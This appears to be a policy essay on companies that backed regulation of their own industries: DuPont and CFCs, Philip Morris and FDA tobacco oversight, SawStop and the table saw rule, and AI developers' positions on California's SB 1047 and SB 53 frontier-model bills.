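There is much less reason to think that DuPont feared lawsuits. A patient could hardly have proved that DuPont's CFCs had caused their skin cancer, and neither Maxwell and Briscoe nor Falkner names liability as a motive.

DuPont's earlier approach to environmental legislation probably made the change easier. Irving Shapiro, a lawyer who became chairman in 1974, thought fighting every environmental bill was counterproductive. In 1980 the company broke with the Chemical Manufacturers Association to support a bill that made companies pay to clean up abandoned hazardous waste.

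The timing suggests different causes for the two reversals. In 1986 the ozone hole made American regulation likely, and the prospect of selling substitutes made a worldwide limit attractive. DuPont's scientists also persuaded its managers that production could not keep growing, but their influence is hard to separate from the fear of regulation, since the same findings produced both. In 1988 science probably determined when DuPont reversed itself. The company had rejected a phase-out only weeks before the panel reported, and nothing about its business had changed in the meantime. But it could act quickly because it had already decided that its future lay in substitutes.

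### What DuPont contributed and what it got in return

Falkner's argument about corporate power explains DuPont's influence better than it explains the company's motives. Governments never seriously considered developing substitutes themselves, so they relied on chemical companies to tell them what was feasible. Falkner calls this influence "technological power". Once the industry conceded that it could develop substitutes within about five years, it was much harder to argue that a phase-out was impossible.

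Grey describes DuPont's March 1988 announcement as the turning point in protecting the ozone layer. Governments had signed the Montreal Protocol six months earlier, so the announcement cannot explain the treaty, but it probably helped to strengthen it. Hoechst, the largest German producer, endorsed a phase-out that December and later brought its own target forward to 1995. Germany then pressed the rest of the European Community to move faster. In London in 1990, governments agreed to end production of the main CFCs by 2000, and in Copenhagen in 1992 they moved the date for most CFCs to 1996.

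Worsening evidence about the ozone layer and companies that found ways to manage without DuPont also drove these changes. Chemical producers had warned that the CFC used to clean electronic circuits would be the hardest to replace. Electronics firms, including AT&T, soon developed other cleaning methods or stopped needing to clean the circuits. World consumption of that CFC fell from 276,700 tonnes in 1988 to 126,500 in 1992. A government that had relied only on the chemical companies' advice would have set too slow a timetable.

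DuPont's support was conditional, because its plans depended on two groups of substitutes. Hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs) still contain chlorine but do less damage to ozone than CFCs. Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) contain no chlorine. The 1987 treaty restricted neither, and DuPont hoped to meet as much as 40 percent of future CFC demand with HCFCs. It argued that even the possibility of regulation would discourage investment in substitutes and so prolong the use of CFCs. The argument was reasonable for a short transition, but leaving the substitutes unregulated also protected DuPont's new factories.

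Congress was not persuaded, and in 1990 it set limits on HCFCs, including an eventual ban on the most widely used one. Governments moved more slowly under the treaty, setting a nonbinding goal in 1990 of ending HCFC use by 2020 if possible and by 2040 at the latest. In 1992 they brought the date forward to 2020, but American negotiators, with French support, won permission to use HCFCs in air conditioners for large buildings until 2030. Producers also avoided having to license their technology to developing countries.

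HFCs solved the ozone problem but are powerful greenhouse gases. CFCs also warm the climate, so replacing them with HFCs was still an improvement, but some users had a better option. In 1992 Greenpeace persuaded a struggling East German manufacturer to build refrigerators that used hydrocarbons, and by 1996 hydrocarbon systems had 90 percent of the German household market. They did not catch on in the United States, where safety rules effectively kept them out and manufacturers had already committed to HFCs. According to a later presentation on the website of EESI, a Washington policy institute, limiting HFCs could avoid more than 100 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, over 15 times US greenhouse gas emissions in 2011. In 2016 governments amended the Montreal Protocol to cut HFCs.

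## Philip Morris and federal tobacco regulation

Philip Morris, the largest American cigarette maker, supported regulation that would let it keep selling cigarettes. Unlike DuPont, which accepted a ban on its product because it expected to sell the replacements, Philip Morris had no replacement ready. In 1996 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) tried to regulate cigarettes as devices for delivering nicotine, and the tobacco companies sued. *Thank You for Regulating*, an article in the *Administrative Law Review*, reports that Philip Morris decided to seek FDA regulation in February 2000, while the case was before the Supreme Court. A month later the Court ruled 5–4 for the companies, finding that Congress had never given the FDA authority over tobacco.

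Philip Morris then spent nine years asking Congress to grant that authority, while R.J. Reynolds, Lorillard and other competitors opposed it. The change also confused the company's allies. When a Philip Morris representative toured tobacco warehouses to persuade farmers, several wore "Keep FDA off the Farm!" caps that the company had given them a few years earlier, according to Convenience Store News' *Philip Morris Touts FDA Regulation of Cigarettes*.

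### What Philip Morris expected from regulation

Lawsuits forced the tobacco companies to release millions of pages of internal documents. McDaniel and Malone used them in *Understanding Philip Morris's pursuit of US government regulation of tobacco* (2005) to study why Philip Morris sought federal regulation. The company's bad reputation was hurting its share price, its political influence and its employees' morale. Executives hoped regulation would make the company look legitimate and responsible, and help it in court. In 2000, Philip Morris also became the first major tobacco company to admit that nicotine is addictive, as Elias, Hendlin and Ling note in *Public versus internal conceptions of addiction* (2018).

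Opposition from competitors made this strategy more valuable to Philip Morris, which wanted the public to notice that it had broken with its industry. An internal memo quoted in Reason's *Strange Bedfellows… but Do They Smoke After?* predicted that other tobacco companies would oppose FDA regulation, and described this as a chance for Philip Morris to stand out as "a good corporate citizen".

Landman, a critic of the industry, summarizes a 1998 discussion paper by Mark Berlind, a Philip Morris lawyer. Berlind argued that the FDA must ban any drug or medical device that is not safe and effective, and that no cigarette could pass that test. He therefore feared that regulation under existing law would lead to "a new Prohibition". He looked at how governments treated fatty foods, guns, alcohol and gambling, and found no case in which an unelected agency could ban the product or order major design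 changes to make it less risky.

Berlind wanted a similar law for cigarettes. The government would keep manufacturers from adding to the inherent risks of smoking and tell the public what those risks were. Adults could then continue to smoke. If informing smokers became the government's job, smokers might also find it harder to blame manufacturers in court.

In February 2000, Philip Morris's support for regulation looked like strategic accommodation, since the Supreme Court might have left the company with a much worse form of it. But the Court's ruling removed that threat, and Philip Morris kept campaigning. It still expected to be restricted eventually. PR Watch's *The Untold Story of How & Why Philip Morris is Pushing for FDA Regulation* quotes a 1995 company report that concluded "it's better to shape the agenda than to stand pat and fight". Philip Morris also told legislators in a letter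 that regulation would make its business more predictable.

Berlind's private paper and the public letter describe similar laws, so by Broockman's test of sincerity, Philip Morris probably wanted such a law. The company was less open about its plans for its opponents. A 1996 strategy document, which PR Watch also quotes, proposed working with moderate anti-smoking groups and encouraging conflicts within the movement.

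Competitors suspected that Philip Morris mainly wanted to protect its market share. They complained that the law would strengthen the market leader's position, according to Reason's *The Long Wait for FDA-Approved Cancer Sticks*. In 2004 the company had roughly half of a $40 billion market, so each percentage point was worth about $400 million in annual sales. A small brand needs advertising to win customers from Marlboro, which smokers already know. If a law restricts advertising for all brands, more smokers will stay with the one they have, and the leader can keep its share while spending less. This would be a form of raising rivals' costs. Philip Morris clearly stood to gain from this, but the internal documents more directly support McDaniel and Malone's explanation, which centers on the company's image and its lawsuits.

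### The secret negotiations

Matt Myers, the president of the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, became the main negotiator for the health groups. The political scientist Michael Givel, quoted in PR Watch, dates the start of secret talks between the Campaign and Philip Morris to November 2001. Neither told even its closest allies. The two were drafting the law together, with Philip Morris as the bootlegger and the Campaign as the Baptist in Yandle's theory.

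The talks broke down in October 2003. Philip Morris blamed a last-minute demand that the FDA have the power to ban cigarettes for adults. Myers called that claim completely false in *Tobacco Bill Negotiations Failed Due to Loopholes Sought by Tobacco Industry* (2003). The two sides had a compromise by the following spring. Roll Call's *How Philip Morris, Tobacco Foes Tied the Knot* (2004) reports that Myers and Berlind walked past each other in silence, avoiding eye contact, after the press conference where legislators announced it.

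The Senate approved the 2004 bill, but the House did not. The House passed a later version by 326 to 102 in July 2008, but the Senate never voted on it, according to the Congressional Research Service. Congress passed the Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act in June 2009, by 79 to 17 in the Senate and 307 to 97 in the House, and President Obama signed it.

### What the Act allowed and what it ruled out

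*Compromise or Capitulation* (Glantz, Barnes and Eubanks, 2009) sets out the Act's main terms. The table compares some of them with what Philip Morris had said it wanted, in Berlind's paper or in its letter to legislators.

| Term of the Act | Philip Morris's earlier position |
|---|---|
| The FDA may not ban all cigarettes | Berlind's main aim |
| The FDA may not require zero nicotine | Fits Berlind's paper |
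| The FDA may require less nicotine and fewer harmful constituents | Goes well beyond Berlind's paper |
| The FDA may not regulate tobacco growing | The letter asked for this |
| Packs must carry larger, graphic warnings | The letter supported FDA power to change warnings |
| Federal product standards displace state ones, except on fire safety | The letter asked for national standards on testing and ingredient disclosure |
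| States may restrict sales and some advertising | No clear match |

According to a hostile blog post, *New Study Shows Proposed FDA Legislation is Philip Morris' Dream Come True* (2005), Givel compared the 2004 bill with principles that Philip Morris had published in 1999 and found it compatible with almost all of them. But the Act gave an agency the power to change what is in a cigarette, which was a real concession because Berlind had wanted to keep that decision away from an agency.

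Philip Morris also got less protection from lawsuits than it had once hoped. In 1997 the tobacco companies negotiated a national settlement that would have given them something close to immunity, but Congress never enacted it. The 2009 Act left smokers' rights under state product liability law unchanged.

The Act banned cigarettes flavored with fruit, candy or cloves but exempted menthol, the flavor in about 70 percent of cigarettes smoked by African Americans. It allowed the FDA to ban menthol later and required an advisory committee to study the question. The exemption is weak evidence of Philip Morris's influence. Members of the Congressional Black Caucus reportedly helped secure it, and it most benefited Lorillard, which made the leading menthol brand, Newport, and opposed the bill. In 2012 the World Trade Organization ruled that it was discriminatory to ban clove cigarettes, most of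 which came from Indonesia, while allowing menthol. The United States kept the exemption and settled the dispute by offering Indonesia other trade concessions.

New tobacco products needed the FDA's permission, but anything on the market by February 15, 2007, could stay there without review. This helped established brands, the biggest of which was Philip Morris's Marlboro.

### Why health groups disagreed

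The American Heart Association, the American Lung Association and the American Cancer Society joined the Campaign in supporting the bargain. They and their allies in Congress thought a compromise with the industry was the only way to give the FDA any authority over tobacco. At the time of the negotiations, Republicans seemed likely to control Washington for years, and the FDA could later strengthen several of the terms through its own rules.

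Glantz and colleagues argued that earlier compromises had helped the industry more than smokers. Congress required warning labels in 1965 but also stopped states from regulating cigarette advertising, and companies later used the labels to defend themselves in court. In 1970 Congress banned cigarette advertisements from television and radio. The ban ended the free airtime that broadcasters had had to give anti-smoking messages, which had affected viewers more than the advertisements had.

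Critics did not object much to the rules barring the FDA from banning cigarettes or eliminating nicotine. They were more concerned that the FDA had to consider whether each standard was technically achievable and whether it would create a black market, since companies could sue over both. They also objected to giving the industry three nonvoting seats on the FDA's scientific advisory committee. They worried about federal preemption of state rules because states had required cigarettes less likely to start fires while the industry was blocking federal action.

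Others thought the law would mislead the public. In Philip Morris's own research, 63 percent of people thought FDA regulation would lead others to believe that cigarettes can be safe, according to UCSF's *Study shows Philip Morris pursued tobacco regulation to enhance its image* (2005). The critics also included the FDA's commissioner, Andrew von Eschenbach, and an association of public health physicians, according to PR Watch's *Senator Reveals Philip Morris Co-Authored FDA Tobacco Bill*. Siegel (2007), a physician who opposed the bill, doubted that any meaningful limits on advertising would survive in the Supreme Court.

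By 2009 the critics could also argue that the bargain was out of date. Democrats controlled Congress and the White House. In May a federal appeals court upheld a ruling that Philip Morris and other companies had broken racketeering law by deceiving the public about smoking. Glantz and colleagues thought health groups should have used both changes to seek better terms.

The votes suggest they had less room than that. On June 8 a Senate motion to limit debate passed 61 to 30, one vote more than it needed. Most of the opposition came from tobacco states, but both senators from Virginia, where Philip Morris USA has its headquarters, supported the bill. Several senators missed the vote, so the true margin may have been wider. Still, Philip Morris would almost certainly have opposed a stronger bill, and a bill it opposed could easily have lost a few supporters. Without the company's support, the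 bill probably would not have become law in 2009, though health groups might have won a better law a few years later.

### What happened after 2009

The share of American adults who smoked fell from about 21 percent in 2009 to about 10 percent in 2024. The decline was faster than in the decade before the Act, so the critics were wrong if they expected FDA regulation to make cigarettes respectable again. But the Act accounts for only a little of it. Congress had raised the federal cigarette tax by 62 cents a pack two months before passing the Act, many smokers later switched to e-cigarettes, and the FDA had not made cigarettes any less addictive.

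Market shares did stay largely stable. Marlboro had a little over 40 percent of US cigarette sales in 2009 and about the same share fifteen years later, although Philip Morris's total share slipped from about half to about 46 percent. The Act can't fully explain this, because the company already had about half the market in 2004 and a 1998 settlement with the states had restricted advertising.

In 2011 R.J. Reynolds, Lorillard and other competitors of Philip Morris sued to block the graphic warnings, and a federal appeals court agreed that the images violated the companies' freedom of speech. Altria, Philip Morris's parent company, did not join the lawsuit but benefited from the ruling, because it could keep the old warnings on its packs without attacking a law it had supported. Siegel's prediction was only partly right, however, because another appeals court upheld most of the Act's limits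 on marketing.

In 2022 the FDA proposed to ban menthol cigarettes. The Biden administration postponed a decision in 2024, and the Trump administration withdrew the rule in January 2025. That same month, the FDA proposed limiting nicotine to 0.7 milligrams per gram of tobacco, roughly 95 percent below the usual level. The Act bars the agency from requiring zero nicotine, but the proposal shows how little that restricts it. A pack-a-day smoker would need about 20 packs a day to get the same nicotine, which undercuts some critics' argument that smokers would make up for weaker cigarettes by inhaling more smoke. No such limit has taken effect. Altria had supported giving the FDA power over cigarettes, but it opposed both proposals, the most important uses of that power.

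Massachusetts and California went further and banned the sale of menthol cigarettes. They could do this because the Act displaced state standards for the product but not state limits on sales. The Act therefore preempted less than its critics had feared, although a state still cannot order manufacturers to reduce nicotine.

The approval system had its largest effect on e-cigarettes, which hardly existed in the United States in February 2007. The FDA extended its rules to them in 2016 and later received applications for millions of products. By late August 2026 it had authorized 48, according to Tobacco Reporter's *FDA Authorizes Three Juul2 Products* (2026). The FDA said 20 to 35 percent of people using one of the newest, a tobacco-flavored pod, had completely stopped smoking after six weeks. If products like this help people quit, slow approvals have probably kept some people smoking. The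 FDA also has to weigh the products' appeal to teenagers, and many sellers ignored the approval requirement.

The FDA is now loosening the system. *Big Tobacco comes out on top after FDA shake-up* (Abutaleb, Rumney and Prentice, 2026) reported that officials thought the agency's new approach to vapes and nicotine pouches could bring hundreds more products to market. In September 2026 the FDA (2026) announced a review of its application rule, citing its experience with the rule and a lawsuit in Texas. The agency had routinely missed its legal deadline because of a backlog, according to Reason's *The FDA Promises To Streamline the Dauntingly Complex Rules for Approving Nicotine Products* (2026). Altria has reason to welcome faster approvals because it now sells e-cigarettes and nicotine pouches and needs new products to make up for its shrinking cigarette sales.

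## SawStop and the table saw rule

A table saw has a motor-driven circular blade that sticks up through a flat table, and the user pushes the wood into it by hand. In *Safety Standard Addressing Blade-Contact Injuries on Table Saws* (2023), its proposal to require safer saws, the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) estimated that 49,176 people needed medical treatment for blade injuries in 2017, about one for every 170 saws in use. About 9 percent of the injuries were amputations. CPSC put the yearly cost at $3.97 billion, or roughly $80,650 per injury.

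SawStop, an Oregon company, makes saws that prevent most of the worst injuries, and it spent two decades asking CPSC to require similar protection on every saw. It was a newcomer trying to make established toolmakers adopt a kind of technology most of them did not sell. DuPont and Philip Morris, by contrast, were the largest companies in their industries when they broke with their competitors.

### How the saw stops

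A SawStop saw puts a small electrical signal on its blade. Dry wood hardly affects the signal, but the human body conducts electricity and stores charge, so the signal changes as soon as skin touches the blade. The saw then drives a brake into the spinning teeth, and the blade's momentum pulls it below the table. The National Consumers League, quoted in Adams's *Consumer group blasts FTC for ‘undermining table saw safety standards’*, says the blade stops in under five milliseconds.

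The user usually gets a shallow cut and then has to buy a new brake cartridge for about $95 and often a new blade. Wet wood and metal also conduct electricity, so users have to switch the system off to cut them.

CPSC proposed to test saws by pushing an artificial finger into the blade at one meter per second. The cut could be no deeper than 3.5 millimeters, because deeper cuts are likely to damage nerves or arteries. At that speed a finger moves one millimeter every millisecond, so a saw has only a few milliseconds to react. SawStop's saw made cuts of 1.5 to 2.8 millimeters in CPSC's tests. A competing saw from Bosch, which used a small explosive charge to drop the blade out of the way, made cuts of 1.8 to 2.5 millimeters.

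### From licensing to a petition

Stephen Gass, a patent attorney, invented the SawStop system in 1999. The New York Times, quoted in the forum thread *NYT article on possible US mandate of SawStop technology*, reported that SawStop was founded in 2000 and at first tried to license the technology to other companies. Ryobi came close to an agreement in 2002, but the deal fell through.

The toolmakers had reasons to refuse besides the royalty. They would have had to redesign their saws, and selling one model with the brake would have made it easier for people injured by a company's other models to argue that those were defective. SawStop later sued several manufacturers, claiming they had conspired not to license its technology, according to Pro Tool Reviews' *SawStop to Release 840 Patent to the Public*. But Stuart (2024) reported in *Companies Allege SawStop Refused to License Safety Tech*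 that some companies say SawStop refused to license it to them.

In April 2003 Gass and his colleagues petitioned the CPSC to require protection against blade injuries on all table saws. Saws with SawStop's brake reached the market the following year. SawStop now competed with the toolmakers and had no customers among them to lose, whereas the airbag suppliers had avoided offending the carmakers they sold to.

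### The proceeding, 2003 to 2026

CPSC took eight years to publish its first notice, in October 2011, and received about 1,600 comments. Meanwhile, the industry relied on voluntary standards published by UL, a product safety organization. UL held ballots in 2015 and 2016 on adding a requirement for systems like SawStop's, and both failed.

CPSC issued a formal proposal in May 2017 after a 3–2 vote (*Safety Standard Addressing Blade-Contact Injuries on Table Saws*, CPSC, 2017). About 66 of the 437 public comments supported regulation. The proposal stalled until October 2023, when the commissioners voted 3–1 to publish a revised version that would have given manufacturers three years to comply. In 2024 lawmakers from both parties objected that a single manufacturer owned the technology, according to Carrier Management (2025). CPSC never held a final vote.

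In May 2025 the Trump administration removed three CPSC commissioners, leaving two. A court briefly reinstated the three before the Supreme Court put that ruling on hold (Morrison Foerster, *CPSC Declares a Regulatory “Turning Point”*). CPSC announced in August that it would drop the table saw rule, and formally withdrew it on September 29. To regulate table saws in future, it will have to publish a new proposal (Federal Register, 2025). In January 2026 CPSC listed the withdrawal among its achievements, under the heading "Prevented a would-be table saw monopoly" (CPSC, 2026).

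The rule's supporters had a weaker case for going to court than State Farm had over airbags, because CPSC had only proposed the table saw rule and was not rescinding a final one.

### What the rule would have cost and saved

The table shows what CPSC expected the rule to cost and save for each new saw over its lifetime, assuming the technology prevents 90 percent of injury costs. Bench saws, which are small and portable, make up about 79 percent of sales. Contractor saws are larger, and cabinet saws are the heaviest and most expensive.

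| Type of saw | Savings from fewer injuries | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Bench | $3,153 | $338 to $1,210 |
| Contractor | $5,175 | $531 to $1,376 |
| Cabinet | $11,579 | $576 to $1,276 |

CPSC estimated that the rule's benefits would exceed its costs by $1.28 billion to $2.32 billion a year. That range is slightly too high because CPSC said it assumed the technology would prevent 90 percent of injuries but calculated the benefits as if it prevented all of them. At 90 percent, the range is about $1.1 billion to $2.1 billion.

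The Power Tool Institute (PTI), the trade group for the large toolmakers, disputed these estimates. Its members sell about 80 percent of American table saws. Among other things, PTI objected that CPSC had underestimated the cost of replacing brakes and blades, which PTI put at $36 a year per saw. That would add only about $190 to the lifetime cost of a bench saw, far too little to cancel the benefits. CPSC wrote at one point that PTI's figure would make the rule cost more than it saved, but this looks like a mistake given CPSC's own numbers.

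PTI had a better argument about blade guards. Since 2010 the voluntary standard has required an improved guard that users can remove in sections. CPSC's own study of injuries in 2017 found that saws without it were about seven times as likely to injure someone. If that is right, new saws were already much safer, and CPSC conceded that the rule's benefits might then only slightly exceed its costs.

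But the study is hard to reconcile with the national injury figures. If the new guards were that effective and half the saws in use had them, the injury rate should have fallen by more than 40 percent. Between 2010 and 2021, emergency-room injuries per saw fell by about 14 percent, and CPSC found no statistically significant trend. One likely reason is that people take the guards off. In PTI's own sample of accidents, more than half of the injured users whose saws came with the new guard had removed it. People who bought newer saws may also have been more careful to begin with.

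The estimates also depend heavily on pain and suffering, which CPSC valued using jury awards and which made up 69 percent of the cost of injuries. Without that component, a safer bench saw would save only about $980, less than CPSC's highest estimate of the cost. It would be wrong to leave pain out, because losing a finger is worse than the medical bill and the missed work, but the case for regulating the cheapest saws is weaker than the headline figures suggest.

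CPSC expected the rule to raise the price of the cheapest bench saws from about $130 to $400 or more, and total sales to fall by 17 to 50 percent. Some people would have kept old saws or cut wood in more dangerous ways, which would have reduced the rule's benefits.

### Small manufacturers and patents

PTI also warned that small manufacturers might go out of business. The SBA Office of Advocacy (2024), which represents small firms within the federal government, thought most or all small table saw makers would leave the market. The harm to these firms would have been real but limited. CPSC counted 23 suppliers, seven of them small, and the small firms that gave figures earned only about 1 to 8 percent of their revenue from table saws, so most could have survived by selling other tools.

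The monopoly objection was stronger. The proposed rule allowed any technology that passed the test, and Bosch and Felder, an Austrian manufacturer, had developed their own systems. The FTC's chairman, Ferguson (2025), was therefore wrong to call SawStop's owner the sole patent holder of finger detection technology. But a company that develops its own system can still infringe someone else's patents, and Bosch's system infringed SawStop's.

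In July 2015 SawStop asked the US International Trade Commission to block imports of Bosch's saw. The commission did so in January 2017, finding that Bosch had infringed two of SawStop's patents. Bosch's saw had performed about as well as SawStop's in CPSC's tests, and its cartridge could be used twice without destroying the blade. The saw was also the best evidence that the rule would not create a monopoly. SawStop had it removed from the market four months before CPSC published its first formal proposal.

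Gass had earlier suggested a royalty of about 8 percent of a saw's wholesale price. But in July 2017 the German company TTS Tooltechnic Systems bought SawStop, and the Power Tool Institute's *Facts About CPSC's Proposed Table Saw Rule* pointed out that the sale cast doubt on any promises Gass had made. CPSC said it could not estimate the royalties, and it left them out of its costs because they transfer money between companies without using up resources. That is standard economics, but it excluded the payments that most worried SawStop's competitors. On CPSC's sales forecasts, every $10 of royalty per saw would have added up to at most $3 million to $5 million a year.

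In February 2024, SawStop offered to give the public one important patent, number 9,724,840, on the day the rule took effect (SawStop, 2024). This was a substantial concession, because the patent covers the technology broadly and does not expire until 2033. But Feldman and Dziak (2024), two commissioners who opposed the rule, noted in *Statement of Commissioners Peter A. Feldman and Douglas Dziak* that it was one of more than 100 patents.

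The timing was also a problem because, PTI argued, SawStop could sue competitors for building prototypes until it released the patent. Competitors needed the three years before the rule took effect to develop their saws, and the offer didn't protect them from lawsuits while they did so. If they had waited for the release, SawStop could have been almost the only company selling saws that met the rule when it began. An immediate license for development work would have solved this.

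In May 2024 SawStop sued Felder for patent infringement. CPSC had cited Felder's system, which uses electromagnets to pull the blade down before a hand touches it, as a sign that competition was possible. One commissioner who supported the rule wrote in CPSC's *Historic Table Saw Rule Could Provide Greatest Net Benefits of Any Rule* that many toolmakers might already have the rights to suitable technology through a joint PTI project. Even if they did, the suits against Bosch and Felder gave them good reason to doubt that they could use it without being sued.

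### Consumer groups, injured users and insurers

SawStop's main allies were consumer groups. The National Consumers League and the Consumer Federation of America (2024) supported the rule in comments to CPSC, and the League said in 2025 that it was building a coalition of victims, doctors and lawmakers. In Yandle's terms, the consumer groups were the Baptists and SawStop was the bootlegger. But SawStop was also the public face of the campaign, so opponents could easily make the debate about its profits.

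Injured users pressured toolmakers by suing them. In 2010 a Massachusetts jury awarded $1.5 million to Carlos Osorio, a flooring worker who had badly hurt his hand on a Ryobi saw without flesh-detection technology. Gass testified for him, and a federal appeals court upheld the verdict in 2011. CPSC later cited the case to support SawStop's estimate that the technology would add no more than $150 to the price of a bench saw. But occasional verdicts of this size did not make large toolmakers redesign all their saws.

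Insurers played no visible part. CPSC's summary of comments on the 2017 proposal named toolmakers, woodworkers, UL and the small business office, but no insurer. Insurers may have stayed out because they had little at stake, far less than auto insurers had in car crashes. By CPSC's figures, medical treatment for table saw injuries cost only about $155 million a year, or $19 for each saw in use, and many health insurers, workers' compensation insurers and public programs shared that bill. Most of the $3.97 billion was for pain and lost earnings, much of which no insurer pays for.

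### Why a working remedy was not enough

SawStop's financial interest was a poor reason to doubt that its saws worked. CPSC had tested the saws itself. It relied on SawStop's data for some estimates, but it based its higher cost estimates largely on figures from PTI and other manufacturers. Gass also kept supporting the rule after selling his stake. In a 2019 comment quoted in *Saw stop ( USA )*, a forum thread, he said he no longer owned any part of SawStop or its patents. The toolmakers had a financial interest too, since they wanted to avoid redesigning their products.

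The company's interest was a much better reason to doubt that it would let others compete. SawStop asked the government to require protection while suing companies that offered such protection for infringing its patents. It had the legal right to do so, and without patents Gass might never have developed the brake. But the lawsuits made the prediction of a monopoly believable, and SawStop's 2024 offer came late and covered too little. An early, binding promise to license all the necessary patents at a modest price would have removed its opponents' best argument.

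Even that might not have been enough, because many woodworkers, the people the rule was meant to protect, opposed it. They wanted to decide for themselves whether a safer saw was worth the money. Some opponents already owned a SawStop. The rule's supporters also needed a majority at CPSC for long enough to pass it. They had one in 2017 and again in 2023, but lost it both times before a final vote.

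ToolGuyd's *Table Saws Might Still Require SawStop-Like Safety Tech* predicted that CPSC would finish the rule once enough of SawStop's patents had expired. Those expirations would weaken the monopoly objection but also leave SawStop with less to gain from campaigning for the rule.

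## AI developers and the California and New York frontier bills, 2024 to 2026

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047, a bill to make frontier developers guard against catastrophes such as biological attacks. Frontier developers are the companies that train the most powerful AI models, defined as those above a legal size threshold. Most are in California, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. None had a patented safety device to sell, so none stood to gain from a mandate in the way SawStop did, but they still disagreed about this bill and the ones that followed.

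### What Anthropic wanted removed from SB 1047

SB 1047 covered models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and $100 million to train. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) summarized the bill's main requirements. Before training a model, developers had to adopt a safety plan and be able to shut the whole system down. Before releasing it, they had to assess whether it could cause serious harm, and they could not release it if the risk was unreasonable. They also had to hire an outside auditor. Early versions of the bill created a new state agency, the Frontier Model Division, to review developers' yearly certifications.

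In July 2024 Anthropic (2024) told the chair of another Assembly committee that it did not support the bill as written, and promised its support only if legislators made all its proposed changes. It agreed that frontier developers should publish safety plans and be honest about them, and wanted a developer to share liability for a catastrophe if a poor plan had contributed to it. But it did not want the state to penalize companies for falling short of official standards before any harm occurred, because nobody yet knew what the standards should be. Anthropic's own safety policy was less than a year old, and the company had found many ambiguities when applying it to a product launch.

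Some of Anthropic's other requests had less to do with scientific uncertainty. It wanted more time to report incidents and wanted to limit whistleblower protection to direct employees. The table compares the company's proposal with SB 1047 before and after the August 2024 amendments, and with SB 53, the narrower bill that California adopted in 2025.

| | SB 1047 before August 2024 | Anthropic's proposal | SB 1047 as passed | SB 53 |
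|---|---|---|---|---|
| New state regulator | Frontier Model Division | None | Board within an existing agency | None |
| Content of safety plan | Must give "reasonable assurance" against catastrophe | Up to the company | Must reflect "reasonable care" | Up to the company |
| Penalties before any harm | Broad | For dishonesty, lack of a plan or imminent danger | For imminent danger | For dishonesty, missing reports or breaking its own plan |
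| Liability after a catastrophe | Yes | Yes, if a poor plan contributed | Yes, with the plan taken into account | None added |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 15 days |
| Contractors protected as whistleblowers | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Cloud companies must check large customers | Yes | No | Yes | No |

Wiener said the August amendments took Anthropic's concerns into account, the Los Angeles Times (2024) reported. He was also responding to other companies. For example, he dropped criminal penalties for perjury, as Anthropic had asked, but the startup investor Y Combinator had also been telling founders that the bill could send developers to jail. One of the bill's cosponsors told CalMatters (2024) that removing the Frontier Model Division weakened the bill, though he still supported it.

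On August 21 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the new version of the bill was about halfway between the original and the one Anthropic had suggested, which the table supports. Anthropic (2024) judged that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs" but said it was not certain. It still worried that the attorney general could seek court orders before any harm occurred, and that a state agency could issue binding rules for auditors. Amodei also doubted that Congress would act in time. His letter helped the bill's supporters, though he did not endorse the bill.

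### The opponents and the veto

Musk's support was clearer. He said the decision was "a tough call" but that California should probably pass the bill, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI safety bill passes California Legislature* (2024). He also said he had favored AI regulation for more than 20 years.

On the day Amodei wrote to Newsom, OpenAI (2024) sent Wiener a letter opposing SB 1047. The company argued that Congress and federal agencies should regulate frontier models, because they had more expertise in national security and because different state laws would slow innovation. Wiener replied that OpenAI had not criticized a single provision, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). He was nearly right, though OpenAI did object to letting California agencies enforce rules about chemical and biological weapons, only because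 they were state agencies.

Google opposed the bill unless legislators amended it. Meta's objections were more closely tied to its business. It let other people download and modify its models, and it feared being held responsible for what they did. The Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI* quotes a letter in which a Meta executive complained of "unrealistic obligations on open source providers" and of a duty to meet standards that did not exist. Anthropic had made much the same complaint about standards.

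The August amendments won over few opponents. In a joint letter published by CCIA (2024), a technology trade group, several associations wrote that the changes did not address most of their core concerns, especially developers' liability for models that other people had altered.

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it imposed strict standards on large models even when people used them for basic tasks. He rejected the argument that California should leave regulation to the federal government.

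### What Anthropic endorsed in SB 53

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics and policy experts to recommend a better approach, and Wiener based SB 53 on their report. It has two levels of duties. Every frontier developer must publish basic information about each new model, report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days and respect protections for whistleblowers. A large frontier developer, one whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year, must also:

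- publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, and follow it
- publish summaries of its risk assessments when it releases a new model
- send the state regular confidential summaries of the risks from models it uses internally

The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with a weapon of mass destruction, a serious crime or cyberattack committed without meaningful human supervision, or a model escaping its developer's control.

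According to the Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, legislators responded to opposition by removing independent audits, which would have begun in 2030, and cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They also raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and removed the attorney general's power to adjust which developers the law covered.

The amended text is dated September 5, 2025. Three days later Anthropic became the first major technology company to endorse the bill, Perlo (2025) reported for NBC News. The California Chamber of Commerce, CCIA and TechNet, a trade group whose members include Google, still opposed it unless legislators made further changes. Anthropic was therefore more clearly a dissenting firm in 2025 than it had been in 2024. OpenAI and Meta took no public position on the bill, according to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit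 that supported it. OpenAI did urge Newsom to align California's rules with federal and international ones.

Anthropic gave up little by endorsing SB 53. Anthropic (2025) wrote that the bill would formalize what it and many other developers already did. The company published a safety policy and detailed reports on its models, and Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft had adopted similar frameworks. Wiener's office likewise said the bill would put voluntary commitments into law. Companies that already write these documents need to do little more than check that they meet the legal requirements, so the law creates more work for competitors that have neglected them.

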